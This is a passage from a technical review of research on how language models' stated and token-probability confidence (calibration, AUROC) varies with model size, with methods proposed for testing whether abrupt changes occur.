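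The two studies used different methods to get confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues first collected the model's answer, then showed the model the question and answer in a new prompt and asked it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli also tried a ten-class scale, but put it in the instructions for answering the question. With those instructions, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. This may be because the instructions were to rate "the answer above" before there was an answer. So none of the small models was fairly tested with the method that produced graded confidence in Gemma 3 27B.

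The difference in discrimination is also small, since one of Cacioli's models, Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.683. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.533, close to chance, for Gemma 3 27B on harder questions. They used a similar ten-class scale and multiple-choice versions of factual questions from SimpleQA. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a supposed threshold, depending on the questions. Cacioli also states that saturation depends on the prompt and the task as well, and is not an intrinsic property of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

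### Small models judging their own answers

The case against a minimum size is stronger for confidence based on token probabilities. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested four open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. The models wrote free-text answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams).

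The researchers measured confidence in nine ways. One was P(True), and two used the probability of the answer's own tokens. The other six had the model write four answers and then compare or judge them. In the method that worked best for the smallest model on two of the tests, the model chose among its four answers, with "None of the above" as an extra option. It then judged the chosen answer $y$ in a separate prompt, and its confidence was

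$$s(y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid y) - p(\text{None of the above})$$

Confidence is therefore high only if the model assigns a high probability to its answer and a low probability to all four being bad. Including this extra option raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for the smallest model and GPT-4.1.

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with model size but AUROC does not systematically depend on it. The table shows each model's AUROC with the best of the nine methods, then its AUROC with P(True) alone.

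| Test and method | Ministral 3, 3 billion | Gemma 4 E4B, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | GPT-OSS, 120 billion | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, best of nine | 0.618 | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| TruthfulQA, P(True) | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.708 |
| MMLU, best of nine | 0.719 | 0.697 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.622 |
| MMLU, P(True) | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.663 | 0.506 | 0.622 |
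| MedMCQA, best of nine | 0.736 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| MedMCQA, P(True) | 0.652 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.639 |

Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes every model look better and could hide a trend with size. But on MMLU, Ministral had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 with all nine methods. Their best values differ by 0.096, almost five times the standard error of the difference by a common approximation. On MedMCQA, Ministral was ahead with seven methods. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was ahead with five, and it led by 0.137 with P(True).

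When confidence is measured only with P(True), a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, is the one whose confidence carries no information. Its AUROC was about 0.50 on all three tests. But the total probability of its answers' tokens gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74, so its output contained information about its errors. P(True) may have failed because it takes the probability of a letter immediately, while GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers.

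On MMLU, the best AUROC rises at every step down in model size, from 0.622 for GPT-4.1 to 0.719 for Ministral, a trend that the overall conclusion obscures. This is unlikely to mean that smaller models are better at judging answers, because each model judged its own, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that answers from smaller models are easier to judge. Ministral got only about a third of the MMLU questions and a fifth of the MedMCQA questions right, and many of its errors may have been easy to recognise.

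Kapikiran and colleagues chose models from different families so that their results would not depend on how one developer trains its models. But they used only one model at each size, so better training in the small models could cancel out an advantage of the large ones. Separately, the prompt for P(True) asked whether an answer was factual, informative, unbiased and safe, so a model could reasonably reject a correct answer that was unhelpful.

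The study is therefore weak evidence that size makes no difference, but good evidence that 3 billion parameters can be enough for informative confidence. Ministral's P(True) was above chance on all three tests, clearly so on two. The study had no models below 3 billion parameters, so a floor could still exist there. If it does, it may be very low, because even the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.570 for token probability.

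### Information that the stated number leaves out

Comparing a model's answer probabilities with its stated confidence can show whether both lack information or only the stated confidence does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, then showed each model its answer in a second prompt and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes.

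| Model | Parameters | AUROC, stated class | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 0.604 | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 0.546 | 0.746 |

Stated confidence had a lower AUROC than token probability in every model, by 0.10 to 0.20. GPT-4o had the most informative token probabilities but nearly the least informative stated confidence. A near-chance AUROC for stated confidence therefore doesn't show that a model is too small to have information about its errors. Recalibration lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032 but did not improve its AUROC. Stated confidence still helped predict which questions each model would decline to answer when it had that option, even after the researchers controlled for token probability.

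Small models show a similar gap. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model's stated confidence was near the maximum on 97.7% of them and had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token probabilities. Cacioli also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activations whether its answer is right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

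In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma 3 27B's activations at the token just after its answer to a question it was confident about, and copied them to the same point in a question it was not confident about. Its stated confidence rose, and copying in the other direction lowered it. The model had therefore formed a confidence signal before it reached the request for a rating. They also found evidence for this mechanism in Qwen2.5 7B. A model of that family and size was among the seven that failed Cacioli's screen, so saturated confidence need not mean that a model has no internal signal.

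Probe results need some caution, because a probe learns from labelled right and wrong answers. It can pick up which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong without detecting anything about a particular answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, illustrate the problem with a simulation in which the chance $q$ of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A confidence signal that equals $q$ and ignores the answer has

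$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2q\,(2q - q^2)\,dq = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Here $2q$ is the density of $q$ among right answers, and $2q - q^2$ is the chance that a random wrong answer has a lower $q$. A signal that tracks only question difficulty can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83. It would still help a reviewer find errors, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

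### Training Gemma 3 4B to state its doubt

If a small model contains the information, training might teach the model to state it. In the same study, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 training questions ten times each. The number of correct attempts set the confidence the model was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but counting correct attempts requires the answer key, so the training targets contained information that the model's own samples could not supply.

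The preregistered attempt failed, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. The attempt used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Most of the target confidences were therefore 95%, and the training data contained hardly any examples of low confidence.

Cacioli then made an unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions, including 729 with a target of 5%, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the target confidences between questions as a control, the AUROC was 0.501. Practice with the format alone therefore did not produce the improvement, which depended on matching the confidences to the right questions.

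The model had learned to state only two values. It gave 494 answers a confidence of 5%, and 22.3% of these were right. It gave 498 answers a confidence of 95%, and 77.1% of these were right. About 77% of all wrong answers and 22% of all right ones therefore had the lower confidence, and the formula for two levels gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.771 - 0.223) = 0.774$$

This is useful discrimination but poor calibration, since both stated values are about 17 or 18 percentage points from the actual accuracy.

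Training also changed the model's answers, lowering accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the new answers may have been easier to judge. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result comes from one model and one unplanned experiment, so it needs replication. Even so, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose by 0.22 without any change in model size, which makes it hard to attribute the original near-chance AUROC to a lack of parameters.

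### Mild trends above 7 billion parameters

Size may still help somewhat in larger models. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence signals on 11 models, with known sizes from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. After they adjusted for differences between model families, signals and question sets, ECE, Brier score and AUROC mostly improved with size, but less than earlier studies had suggested. They attribute the smaller effect to testing more signals than earlier work, which often considered only one or two.

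They also measured how much confidence changes when a model gives an answer with a different meaning to the same question. This sensitivity improved slightly with model size, but unevenly across confidence signals and model families. Stated confidence was nearly the same for different answers to one question, with an average sensitivity score of 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about lesser-known facts, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.64 and 0.66 on the two tests, compared with 0.73 and 0.80 for P(True) on the same models.

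## How to test for an abrupt change

Researchers built most of the model series discussed so far for other purposes, with few sizes, wide gaps between them, and only one training run per size. In a better test, researchers would first choose the confidence signal, the measure, and the widest range of sizes over which a change would count as abrupt. A twofold range in parameter count is a reasonable limit. If researchers choose the limit after seeing the results, almost any bend in a curve can count as abrupt.

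### Training the size series

The models should share an architecture, a tokenizer, training data and any training after pretraining, and differ only in size. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two such series, each with seven models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with about four in the Anthropic series.

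Seven model sizes may still be too few. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted curves to the published results of GPT-3, which came in eight sizes. On some tasks, seven sizes were enough to predict the eighth. On many others, results varied so much between training runs that accurate prediction would have needed considerably more sizes. They also found that results vary more between runs when model size is scaled than when training-set size is scaled.

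Testing for an abrupt change requires several training runs at each model size, differing only in random choices such as the starting weights. With one run per size, the smallest model to succeed would depend partly on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten such runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions, at a point that differed from run to run.

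These Pythia models could also be used for a first test of confidence that needs little compute. Each run has 154 saved versions, 7,700 in all, and anyone could compute the calibration and discrimination of their token probabilities. The questions would have to be easy because the models are too small for hard exams.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

The width of a change depends on how the researcher measures scale. Hu and colleagues gave each model up to 20 training tokens per parameter, so by the rule of six operations per parameter and token, a model with $N$ parameters needs about

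$$6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

operations. A change within a twofold range of parameters then covers a fourfold range of computation.

Pretraining loss is a third option. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted accuracy against loss for versions of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter OpenLLaMA models saved during training. Models of different sizes performed about equally at the same loss, both before and after fine-tuning. A single training run can therefore provide many closely spaced points with little extra compute.

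Researchers can train models of each size on several amounts of text to test whether an abrupt change depends on loss or on size. If calibration or discrimination changes at the same loss in every model, size matters only because it lowers the loss. If the change occurs at the same number of parameters regardless of the amount of training text, it depends on size itself.

### Shared answers and the models' own

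Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers are easier to judge, so researchers should collect answers from models of every size and have every model judge all of them. The AUROC on this shared set shows whether larger models are better judges. Each model should also judge its own answers, because that is the situation users face.

The shared set should include both right and wrong answers to each question. If confidence is then compared only between answers to the same question, a model gains no advantage from recognising which questions are hard.

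### What to record for each model

Researchers should report the Brier score alongside the score the model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Splitting the Brier score into miscalibration and discrimination shows which of the two improved, unless answers that previously shared the same confidence now have different ones. To estimate the ECE that chance alone would produce, researchers can keep the model's confidences, simulate whether each answer is correct using its confidence as the probability, and compute the ECE over many such simulations.

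The AUROC needs a count of ties. If a right answer has the higher confidence in a share $G$ of all pairs of right and wrong answers, and the two tie in a share $T$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = G + \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Tiny changes in confidence could move the AUROC to any value between $G$ and $G + T$. A model with $G = 0.15$ and $T = 0.75$ has an AUROC of 0.525, but breaking its ties could move the AUROC anywhere from 0.15 to 0.90. A jump in AUROC that coincides with a sharp fall in $T$ may therefore come from rounding. A histogram of all stated confidences would show whether it did.

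Unusable answers can also produce a false jump. In Shen's experiments, the smallest Llama model followed the required format in only 27.7% of its responses, but a more lenient program recovered a usable confidence from 71.6%. All the other models followed the format over 96% of the time. A researcher who kept only the correctly formatted responses would compare about a quarter of the smallest model's answers, which are not a random sample, with nearly all of the next model's. Researchers should therefore compute the AUROC twice, once without the unusable answers and once with all of them assigned the lowest confidence.

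### Matching accuracy

Calibration can improve while confidence stays fixed, if accuracy rises towards it, so neighbouring models need to be compared at equal accuracy. One simple method is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose the smaller model answers 250 of 600 questions correctly, the larger answers 350 correctly, and both are right on 220. Both are then wrong on another 220. Each model is right on half of these 440 questions, so any difference in ECE or AUROC must come from the confidences.

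This method leaves out the questions on which the larger model improved, which may be the ones where its confidence matters most, so the comparison can only supplement the full results. Randomly discarding wrong answers until the accuracies match would not help with discrimination, because the expected AUROC does not depend on the number of right and wrong answers.

### Fitting a curve with a break

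The researcher can then fit a smooth curve and a curve with a break. Caballero and colleagues provide a formula for the latter, which with a single break is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $x$ is the scale, $y$ is a measure such as the ECE, and $a$ is the value that $y$ approaches at very large scale if it keeps falling. After subtracting $a$, the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes both well below and well above $d$, with slopes of $-c_0$ and $-(c_0 + c_1)$. The constant $f$ sets how gradually the slope changes. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens while $(x/d)^{1/f}$ rises from 1/9 to 9, so $x$ grows by a factor of $81^f$. That is an 81-fold increase in scale when $f = 1$ and a 1.6-fold increase when $f = 0.1$. By the twofold limit, a break is abrupt only if $f$ is below about 0.16.

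Caballero and colleagues use a much looser criterion, counting any curve with at least one break as emergent, however gradual the break. Nearly every plot in their paper meets it. Their formula is still a good description of how networks scale. In a comparison of five formulas that used the amount of training data as the scale, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

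They also fitted the formula to AUROC, but for detecting inputs unlike the training data, not for separating right answers from wrong ones. They fitted it to the ECE of Anthropic's models on lettered BIG-Bench questions as well. But Kadavath and colleagues describe only four model sizes, and a curve with one break has six constants, so a close fit cannot show that calibration has a break. A rise from one plateau to another needs two breaks, one where it starts and one where it ends, and therefore up to nine constants.

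The formula cannot reliably predict a sharp break beyond the data it was fitted to. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and averaged results over more than 1,000 seeds for each amount of training data. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the later results only after including networks trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was. A smooth curve that fits small models well therefore does not prove that larger models will follow it.

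The researcher should hold out some model sizes in the middle of the series as well as the largest, and compare how well the smooth and broken curves predict the results at those sizes. The smooth curve must be able to bend, because a broken curve will predict better than a straight line whenever AUROC levels off, as it must when it approaches 1.

Testing every possible position for a break also makes a false alarm more likely. A series of ten sizes has nine gaps, and if a researcher tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, at least one gives a false alarm 37% of the time. To correct for this, the researcher can generate thousands of artificial series by adding realistic noise to the fitted smooth curve, then search each for its best break. The break in the real data is convincing only if it improves the fit more than nearly all of the artificial ones do. Its position also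 needs a margin of error. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting such curves do not give one.

If a break survives these checks, the last step is to train models inside the suspected interval. A good place to try this is the steep rise in the AUROC of stated confidence that Tao and colleagues found between the two smallest Qwen3 models with reasoning on. The rise is too large to be sampling noise, but the models differ in size by nearly a factor of three, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Training three more models, with about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 billion parameters, would show whether the rise is spread across the interval or falls within a 1.3-fold range.

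### What breakthroughness measures

The creators of BIG-Bench proposed a quicker screen that needs no curve fitting. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the two formulas. For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size,

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

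where $I$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest. One huge step raises the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects their median, so a series with an isolated jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

| AUROC at five sizes | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
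| 0.48, 0.50, 0.49, 0.63, 0.62 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.490, 0.492, 0.491, 0.630, 0.629 | 89 | 2.0 |

The last two invented series have almost the same jump, but their breakthroughness differs by a factor of nine because the scores before and after the jump are noisier in one series. If those scores did not vary, breakthroughness would be infinite. The formula also ignores the distance between model sizes, so a steady trend gets a higher value if one gap is much wider than the rest, as in the Gopher series. Breakthroughness can identify series that deserve a closer look, but it cannot locate a break, measure its width or show whether noise explains it. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same formula in their survey of BIG-Bench, also warn that a high value only suggests emergence.

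The test's result can depend on the random seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count, using 250 seeds at each size, and computed both measures for each seed's series. With the same data and settings, one seed produced a nearly straight trend and another produced a sudden improvement.

### Five Qwen2.5 models on TruthfulQA

Shen's results for Qwen2.5 show how much data a test for a break requires. The AUROC of stated confidence on TruthfulQA rises at every size, but each value comes from only 617 questions. The usual estimate of its standard error is a formula by Hanley and McNeil, printed in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with lung failure. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, it is

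$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

The formula needs only the AUROC and the two counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with a method that uses every individual score, and found that the two agreed very closely across forty data sets.

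The counts in the next table follow from the models' accuracies. The last column gives each step divided by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

| Parameters | Right | Wrong | AUROC | Standard error | Step | Step in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 138 | 479 | 0.477 | 0.028 | | |
| 1.5 billion | 265 | 352 | 0.495 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
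| 3 billion | 364 | 253 | 0.537 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | 427 | 190 | 0.581 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 484 | 133 | 0.629 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 1.4 |

The whole rise of 0.152 is 4.0 standard errors, so discrimination almost certainly improved, although no single step is large enough to rule out chance. If the improvement was abrupt, one step should be larger than its neighbours. The step from 7 to 14 billion parameters is 0.004 larger than the one before it, and the standard error of that difference is 0.060. This test could detect an acceleration only if it were at least about 0.12, which is most of the entire rise.

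Fitting curves leads to the same conclusion. The misfit in the next table is the sum of squared distances between the curve and the measured values, with each distance in standard errors. If a curve is correct, its misfit should be close to the number of model sizes minus the number of fitted constants.

| Curve | Fitted constants | Misfit | Expected misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change with size | 1 | 23.6 | 4 |
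| Straight line against the logarithm of size | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Flat at 0.5 up to 1.5 billion, then a straight line | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| One jump between 3 and 7 billion, flat on both sides | 3 | 4.9 | 2 |

The data rule out a constant AUROC, but a steady rise and a bend away from chance fit them equally well. A single jump fits worse, though a misfit of 4.9 would arise about one time in ten even if the jump were real. Predicting the largest model's AUROC from the other four models doesn't distinguish a steady rise from a jump either. A straight line predicts 0.602, a jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters predicts that AUROC stays at 0.581, and the measured 0.629 is within the margin of error of both. The formula for a broken curve can't be tested on these data because it has more constants than there are models.

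These calculations make two simplifications. They treat the five estimates as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of a difference between two correlated AUROCs as

$$V(\hat\theta_1) + V(\hat\theta_2) - 2\,C(\hat\theta_1, \hat\theta_2)$$

where $C$ is their covariance. If the correlation were 0.5, the largest step would be 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.4. Formulas for $C$ usually assume that the same cases are positive in both tests, whereas two models get different questions right. It is safer to resample the questions many times and recompute both AUROCs each time.

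The calculations also assume no ties, but ties are common in stated confidence and make the AUROC vary less. If 80% of a model's answers had the same confidence, the standard error near an AUROC of 0.5 would be about 30% smaller. Both corrections could strengthen the evidence that the individual steps are improvements, but they would not make any step look more abrupt, because the last three steps are nearly equal.

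TruthfulQA has too few questions for this test, so a larger exam would help more. With MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and similar accuracies, the standard error for comparing neighbouring steps would fall from 0.060 to about 0.014.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Small models may succeed so rarely that an ordinary test scores them at zero, which hides any gradual improvement before a jump. Hu and colleagues used a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until one or two are right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If a model needs $K$ attempts to get $r$ right answers, its estimated success rate is $r/K$. They measured success rates of around 0.001% in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

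Under the power law for token loss that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, the success rate of a model with $N$ parameters should be about

$$P(N) = \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha})$$

so plotting $\log(-\log P)$ against $\log N$ gives a straight line. Suppose a model succeeds 0.001% of the time and $\alpha = 0.5$. Models 4, 16 and 64 times as large would then succeed 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% of the time. On a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each, the two smallest would probably score zero or close to it, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Hu and colleagues used such a line to predict their largest model's success rate on programming problems to within 0.05%.

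On some tasks the line curved because success rose faster with model size than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The curves were still smooth, so success can rise faster than predicted without an abrupt jump.

PassUntil works only where a random guess has almost no chance of being right. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", from a task of guessing films from emojis. The method therefore cannot detect a small rise in AUROC above its chance level of 0.5. Separating 0.52 from 0.50 by three standard errors takes about 7,500 answers, half of them right.

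Repeated sampling can still help researchers study confidence. They can use it to measure how often a small model states a usable number, and to get some right answers from models that otherwise give none, so that the AUROC is defined. But those rare right answers may be lucky guesses, in which case there would be no reason to expect higher confidence in them than in the wrong answers.

### Moving a threshold by fine-tuning

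Snell and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning moves the point at which performance first rises above chance. They modelled performance as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and as a straight line after that:

$$\mathrm{performance} = A\,\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

On MMLU and school mathematics, fine-tuning moved the threshold to weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. The threshold followed a simple function of the number of examples $D$,

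$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fitted this function to models that still scored at chance when prompted with a few examples, then extrapolated it down to the small number of examples that a prompt contains. On four tests, this predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which prompted models would start to improve, and in some cases it worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point. The threshold also appeared in the probability of the right answer on the two tests they checked this way, so it did not depend on an all-or-nothing metric.

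The same experiment would work for stated confidence. Researchers could fine-tune models of every size to state a realistic confidence, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If more examples keep lowering the model size at which AUROC rises above 0.5, the original threshold reflected how easily a prompt could bring out the information. If that size does not change, the smaller models probably lack the information or the capacity to use it.

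Fine-tuning also teaches models new things, such as which subjects they usually get wrong. Snell and colleagues saw a similar effect. Fine-tuning raised performance slightly even below the threshold, which they attribute mostly to trivial patterns in the training data. A control group trained on shuffled confidences, like Cacioli's, would show how much of the improvement comes from practice with the format, and testing on subjects absent from the training data would show how much comes from learning which subjects are hard.

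### Seeds that split into two groups

An average over seeds can hide that each model has either learned a skill or failed to. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the networks formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As the networks grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common result jumped when that group became the larger one.

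The same could happen with confidence. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.5 if it has not learned to express its uncertainty and 0.7 if it has.

| Size | Share of seeds that learn | Average AUROC | Most common AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Second | 30% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Third | 60% | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 90% | 0.68 | 0.7 |

A researcher with one seed per size would most likely see a jump between the second and third sizes. The jump would be real for those models, but in a second series it could easily occur between different sizes. A researcher who trains only a few seeds may also miss a small group of successes. If each seed has a 10% chance of success, ten seeds will all fail about a third of the time.

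Zhao and colleagues found the same split in language models on MMLU, an exam relevant to model confidence. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group had near 0% accuracy because it had not learned to answer with a letter, and the other scored 25% or above. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored at about the level of guessing or higher, and the smaller models did too when the mixture contained more MMLU questions.

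The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU, a continuous measure, and Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, confirmed it. The metric therefore did not create the two groups. But the models kept most of their original weights, so they may vary less than models trained from scratch.

One change in these experiments was abrupt. In the addition task, networks with fewer than three layers never succeeded often enough to form a second group, but at three layers the group appeared at once. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result jumped only at a larger size, so a study with a single run at each size would have overestimated the minimum.

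When a jump appears in a single run, researchers can look for its cause inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each part of the network draws on) from the first saved version that could do a task and copied them into the version just before it. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. If the same procedure reproduced a jump in AUROC, and the heads linked letters to options, the jump would reflect a newly learned answer format rather than better self-knowledge.

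### How to read the results

The verdicts in the last table assume that the researcher fixed the signal, the measure and the twofold limit in advance.

| Result | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| ECE falls sharply while accuracy rises and stated confidences stay the same | Leaves open whether confidence changed, since accuracy explains the fall | No evidence |
| A continuous measure of calibration improves within a twofold range, at matched accuracy and in most seeds | Supports an abrupt change | No evidence |
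| AUROC on shared answers leaves 0.5 within a twofold range, with few ties and in most seeds | No evidence | Supports an abrupt change |
| AUROC jumps for stated confidence but rises gradually for token probability | Leaves it open | Supports a jump in what the model states, counts against one in the information it has |
| A jump disappears after allowing for ties, unusable answers or the number of bins | Counts against that jump | Counts against that jump |
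| Models added inside the interval show a steady trend | Counts against, if the trend is in a calibration measure | Counts against, if the trend is in AUROC |
| A broken curve predicts held-out sizes no better than a smooth one | Counts against only if the test could have detected a break | The same |
| Fine-tuning moves the threshold to smaller models | Counts against a fixed minimum size, leaves open a jump in untuned models | The same, if shuffled confidences have no such effect |
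| Seeds form two groups, and the successful share grows gradually | Supports jumps in single runs if a continuous measure also splits, counts against a fixed size | Supports jumps in single runs, counts against a fixed size |
| A model passes a fixed requirement that smaller ones failed | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Only two sizes differ, with a wide gap between them | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
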